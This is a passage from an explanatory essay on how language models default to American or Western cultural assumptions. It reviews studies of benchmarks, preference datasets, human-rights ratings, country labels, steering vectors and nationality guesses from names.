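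A benchmark score averaged over many countries can mislead in the same way. If a model scores 90% on questions from half the countries and 50% on questions from the rest, its average of 70% is 20 points away from its score on either half.

### One benchmark for everyone

Researchers need a shared benchmark to compare systems, but it doesn't have to be American. Scores on a test with equal numbers of questions from 20 countries would be just as comparable. The main obstacle is that older systems have scores only on the older tests. Developers could get around this by reporting scores on both the old and new tests for a few years.

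Models seem to rank in broadly the same order on factual questions from different countries, but people's preferences between models may vary more. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk with 21 models and rate the replies. Compared with its overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants from the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those from Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Rankings also differed noticeably between random groups of 100 participants, so some of these shifts could be due to chance.

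### Norms that protect people's rights

The last defence of a US default concerns values. Some views common in WEIRD countries, such as support for equality between the sexes, also protect people's rights. If a developer makes a model reflect more of the world's opinions, the model may start to endorse discrimination.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving World Values Survey questions to five models. For each model, they ranked the countries in the survey by how closely people's answers matched the model's. They then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five parts of the WEIRD acronym. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

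Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then labeled whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and the majority decided. Two of the researchers also labeled 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling disagreements, and the models' labels matched the final human labels 91% of the time. The table shows the match with the "Western" ranking and the percentage of answers that violated each document.

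| Model | Match with Western ranking | Universal Declaration | South-East Asia | Arab states | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The paper concludes that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4% more likely to violate human rights. This holds against GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, but GPT-3.5, the most Western model in the table, did almost exactly as well as Qwen, and Llama 3 did worse. Across the five models, a closer Western match went with fewer violations under the Universal Declaration (correlation −0.59) but more under the South-East Asian charter (+0.58). Five models are too few to establish either pattern.

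Some of the violations are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. The paper lists this answer as a violation of political rights, but it describes elections, and in some countries it is accurate.

The individual answers support this defence better than the totals do. When asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few people would want a model to move closer to the Tajik answers. But when asked how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives, GPT-3.5 chose "not at all", as did 77% of Singaporeans but only 23% of Kenyans. The defence does not cover this answer, because wrongly reassuring Kenyans about the police does not protect their rights.

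The defence therefore supports human rights more than it supports a Western default, let alone an American one. The African, Arab and South-East Asian charters share many of the same principles, and a model can follow a rule against endorsing violence without assuming that its user lives in the United States. Zhou and colleagues suggest Constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them, although they expect it to resolve the tension only partly.

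### Naming the country in papers and training data

The easiest remedy is for researchers to name the country of every sample, just as they name the language they study under the Bender rule. This takes a few words, and later researchers wouldn't have to guess where participants lived. It may do less to change how people read the results, since naming a country in a title didn't significantly change students' ratings of relevance.

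Developers could also keep more regional English in their training data by testing their filters on pages from Lagos and Manila and relaxing the rules that remove too many. This would also let in more junk and more pages in other languages. The studies of filters counted the removed pages but didn't train models with those pages restored, so they don't show how much restoring them would help.

Another possibility is to label text with its origin. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models on English-language news from four continents. They put each article's web address, country and continent at the top for some models and left these labels out for others. They then asked questions such as which agency publishes the census, once for each of two countries with different answers. A model passed if its preference moved toward the right answer for both countries.

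When each question came with its country, the labels raised the pass rate from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. These gains are small, but the labels were already available in the news collection. Models trained with the labels also needed less text to reach a given accuracy in predicting words. Even the best model failed about three quarters of the pairs, so labelling does not remove the need for a more capable model.

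### Collecting preferences in more countries

Developers can also change whose preferences they use in post-training. Participants in the PRISM dataset earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying all 1,500 of them would have cost about £16,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The dataset links each rating to details such as the participant's countries of birth and residence, so researchers can check which groups of people a model suits. However, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

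Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. Models chosen by men alone tended to suit other people less well than models chosen by a representative sample. They used only the British and American samples for this, so the result doesn't show what happens when a whole country is left out.

Recruiting people from more countries won't help much if they have to choose between nearly identical answers. If a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but they can't express that preference when all four replies are secular.

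Language models commonly seem to express a narrower range of values than people do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each chose between replies selected to express different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 models left to write their own replies in English almost always expressed secular and self-expression values. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of people's preferences.

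On average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four replies from one model included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies together and make them "represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

They then used both kinds of reply to train Llama models toward particular values. Models trained on the varied replies expressed the chosen value better than the original models in about 70 to 90% of comparisons, while those trained on the ordinary replies did so in only about half, no better than chance. GPT-4o stood in for the annotators and also judged the results, so although the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from suitable data, it doesn't show that users in Brazil or India were more satisfied.

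The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, so their pay was probably a large expense, but asking for more varied replies adds almost nothing to the cost. None of the five countries is in Africa, so the dataset would do little to help the Kenyan and Nigerian users who complained of poor cultural awareness.

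### Testing without translation

Global MMLU showed that American content remained in MMLU after translation. Questions written locally avoid this problem, but somebody has to collect and check them in every country. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach that requires less local work. The researchers asked models in 13 languages to write short texts about everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. Another model picked out the dishes, and a program looked them up in Wikidata, a multilingual database that often records where a dish comes from. Native speakers only had to check the prompts.

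One of the scores is the share of items that come from the country in the prompt. In one example, the diner had Peking duck when the prompt was in English, but rice and grilled meat when it was in Arabic. A model that named Peking duck for every Chinese dinner would get a perfect score, so the researchers also counted how many different items each model mentioned. The method may still miss local dishes that are not in Wikidata.

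The paired questions in *MAPLE* address a different weakness of ordinary tests. If half of a test's questions are about the United States and half about India, a model that always gives the American answer will score 50%, but it will score zero if it only gets credit for answering both questions in a pair correctly.

### Knowledge that models have but don't use

GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. When the question mentioned Japan, the model answered green, which is correct for that country. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found this kind of gap in most of the seven models they tested.

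Researchers gave models questions with a choice between an American answer and a local one, such as George or Sergey for a common name. They compared questions in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with English versions that began with a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Models usually did at least 10 percentage points better on the English versions. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small model called Aya answering in Bengali.

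The models' poor Bengali could explain part of that gap, because the comparison changed the language as well as naming the country. But the gaps became much smaller when a question in the local language began with a local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, so the models must already have had much of the relevant knowledge.

This is why some remedies are cheap. Teaching a model about Turkey means finding Turkish text and paying for more training, but a developer can tell it that the user lives in Turkey by adding a sentence to the prompt, based on the user's phone region setting or their answer to a question. Phone settings can be wrong for travellers and migrants, so users need a way to correct them. Asking the user avoids this problem, and GPT-4o sometimes seemed to detect missing context. When the prompt gave no cultural context, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about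 cities and 32% of those about names.

Stating the country doesn't always work. In LocQA, models still gave some American answers when the question named another country. Stating the country also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activity of three small models as they answered questions about different cultures. Cultures with little text online were less likely to be confused with dominant ones, probably because the models knew so little about them. Zhao and colleagues dropped Hausa and Yoruba from their study because the open models wrote poor text in those languages, often unrelated to the prompt. Speakers of these languages need models trained on more local text, which a country setting can't provide.

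Naming the country also made stories more alike and more stereotypical. Veselovsky and colleagues tried to avoid this with steering, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They recorded the activity, a long list of numbers, for prompts with and without a statement of where the user lives. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with country}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without country}}$$

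They then added a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity while it wrote its answer. The table shows the percentage of local answers with each method. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Country | Language only | Steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Steering produced fewer local answers than stating the country, but a model rated its stories as more varied and less stereotypical. Steering also requires access to the steered model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Stating the country is clearly better when someone asks for an emergency number, because variety isn't useful there. Steering may be more useful for stories.

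### Guessing a nationality from a name

A model without an American default may rely on other clues about the user, most obviously their name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested this with 900 popular first names from 30 countries. They wrote "My name is" and a name before requests for suggestions about food, clothing or traditions, and had another model judge whether each reply favoured a particular culture. For comparison, they also made the requests without a name.

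Names had the largest effect on advice about clothing. The average share of replies that favoured a given culture rose from 7.1% without a name to 12.1% with a name from that culture. Korean and Russian names raised one Llama model's rate of Korean and Russian suggestions by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect on suggestions from those countries or even reduced them.

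Adapting to names can also bring back the American default. Mark is a common name in several English-speaking countries, but it led to American suggestions in 10.1% of cases and Canadian ones in only 1.0%. Maria led to American suggestions in 9.1% and Portuguese ones in 0.8%.

The study didn't ask users what they wanted, and some people with Korean names may welcome Korean suggestions. But a name is weak evidence of where someone lives, and Pawar and colleagues argue for showing users a model's assumptions so that they can correct them. Even knowing which country someone lives in is little help in predicting their tastes or values, because people differed widely within each of the five countries in the Community Alignment survey. If a woman in Toronto with a Korean name asks what to wear to a wedding, it makes sense for a model to assume Canadian weather, but not to recommend a hanbok because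 of her name.
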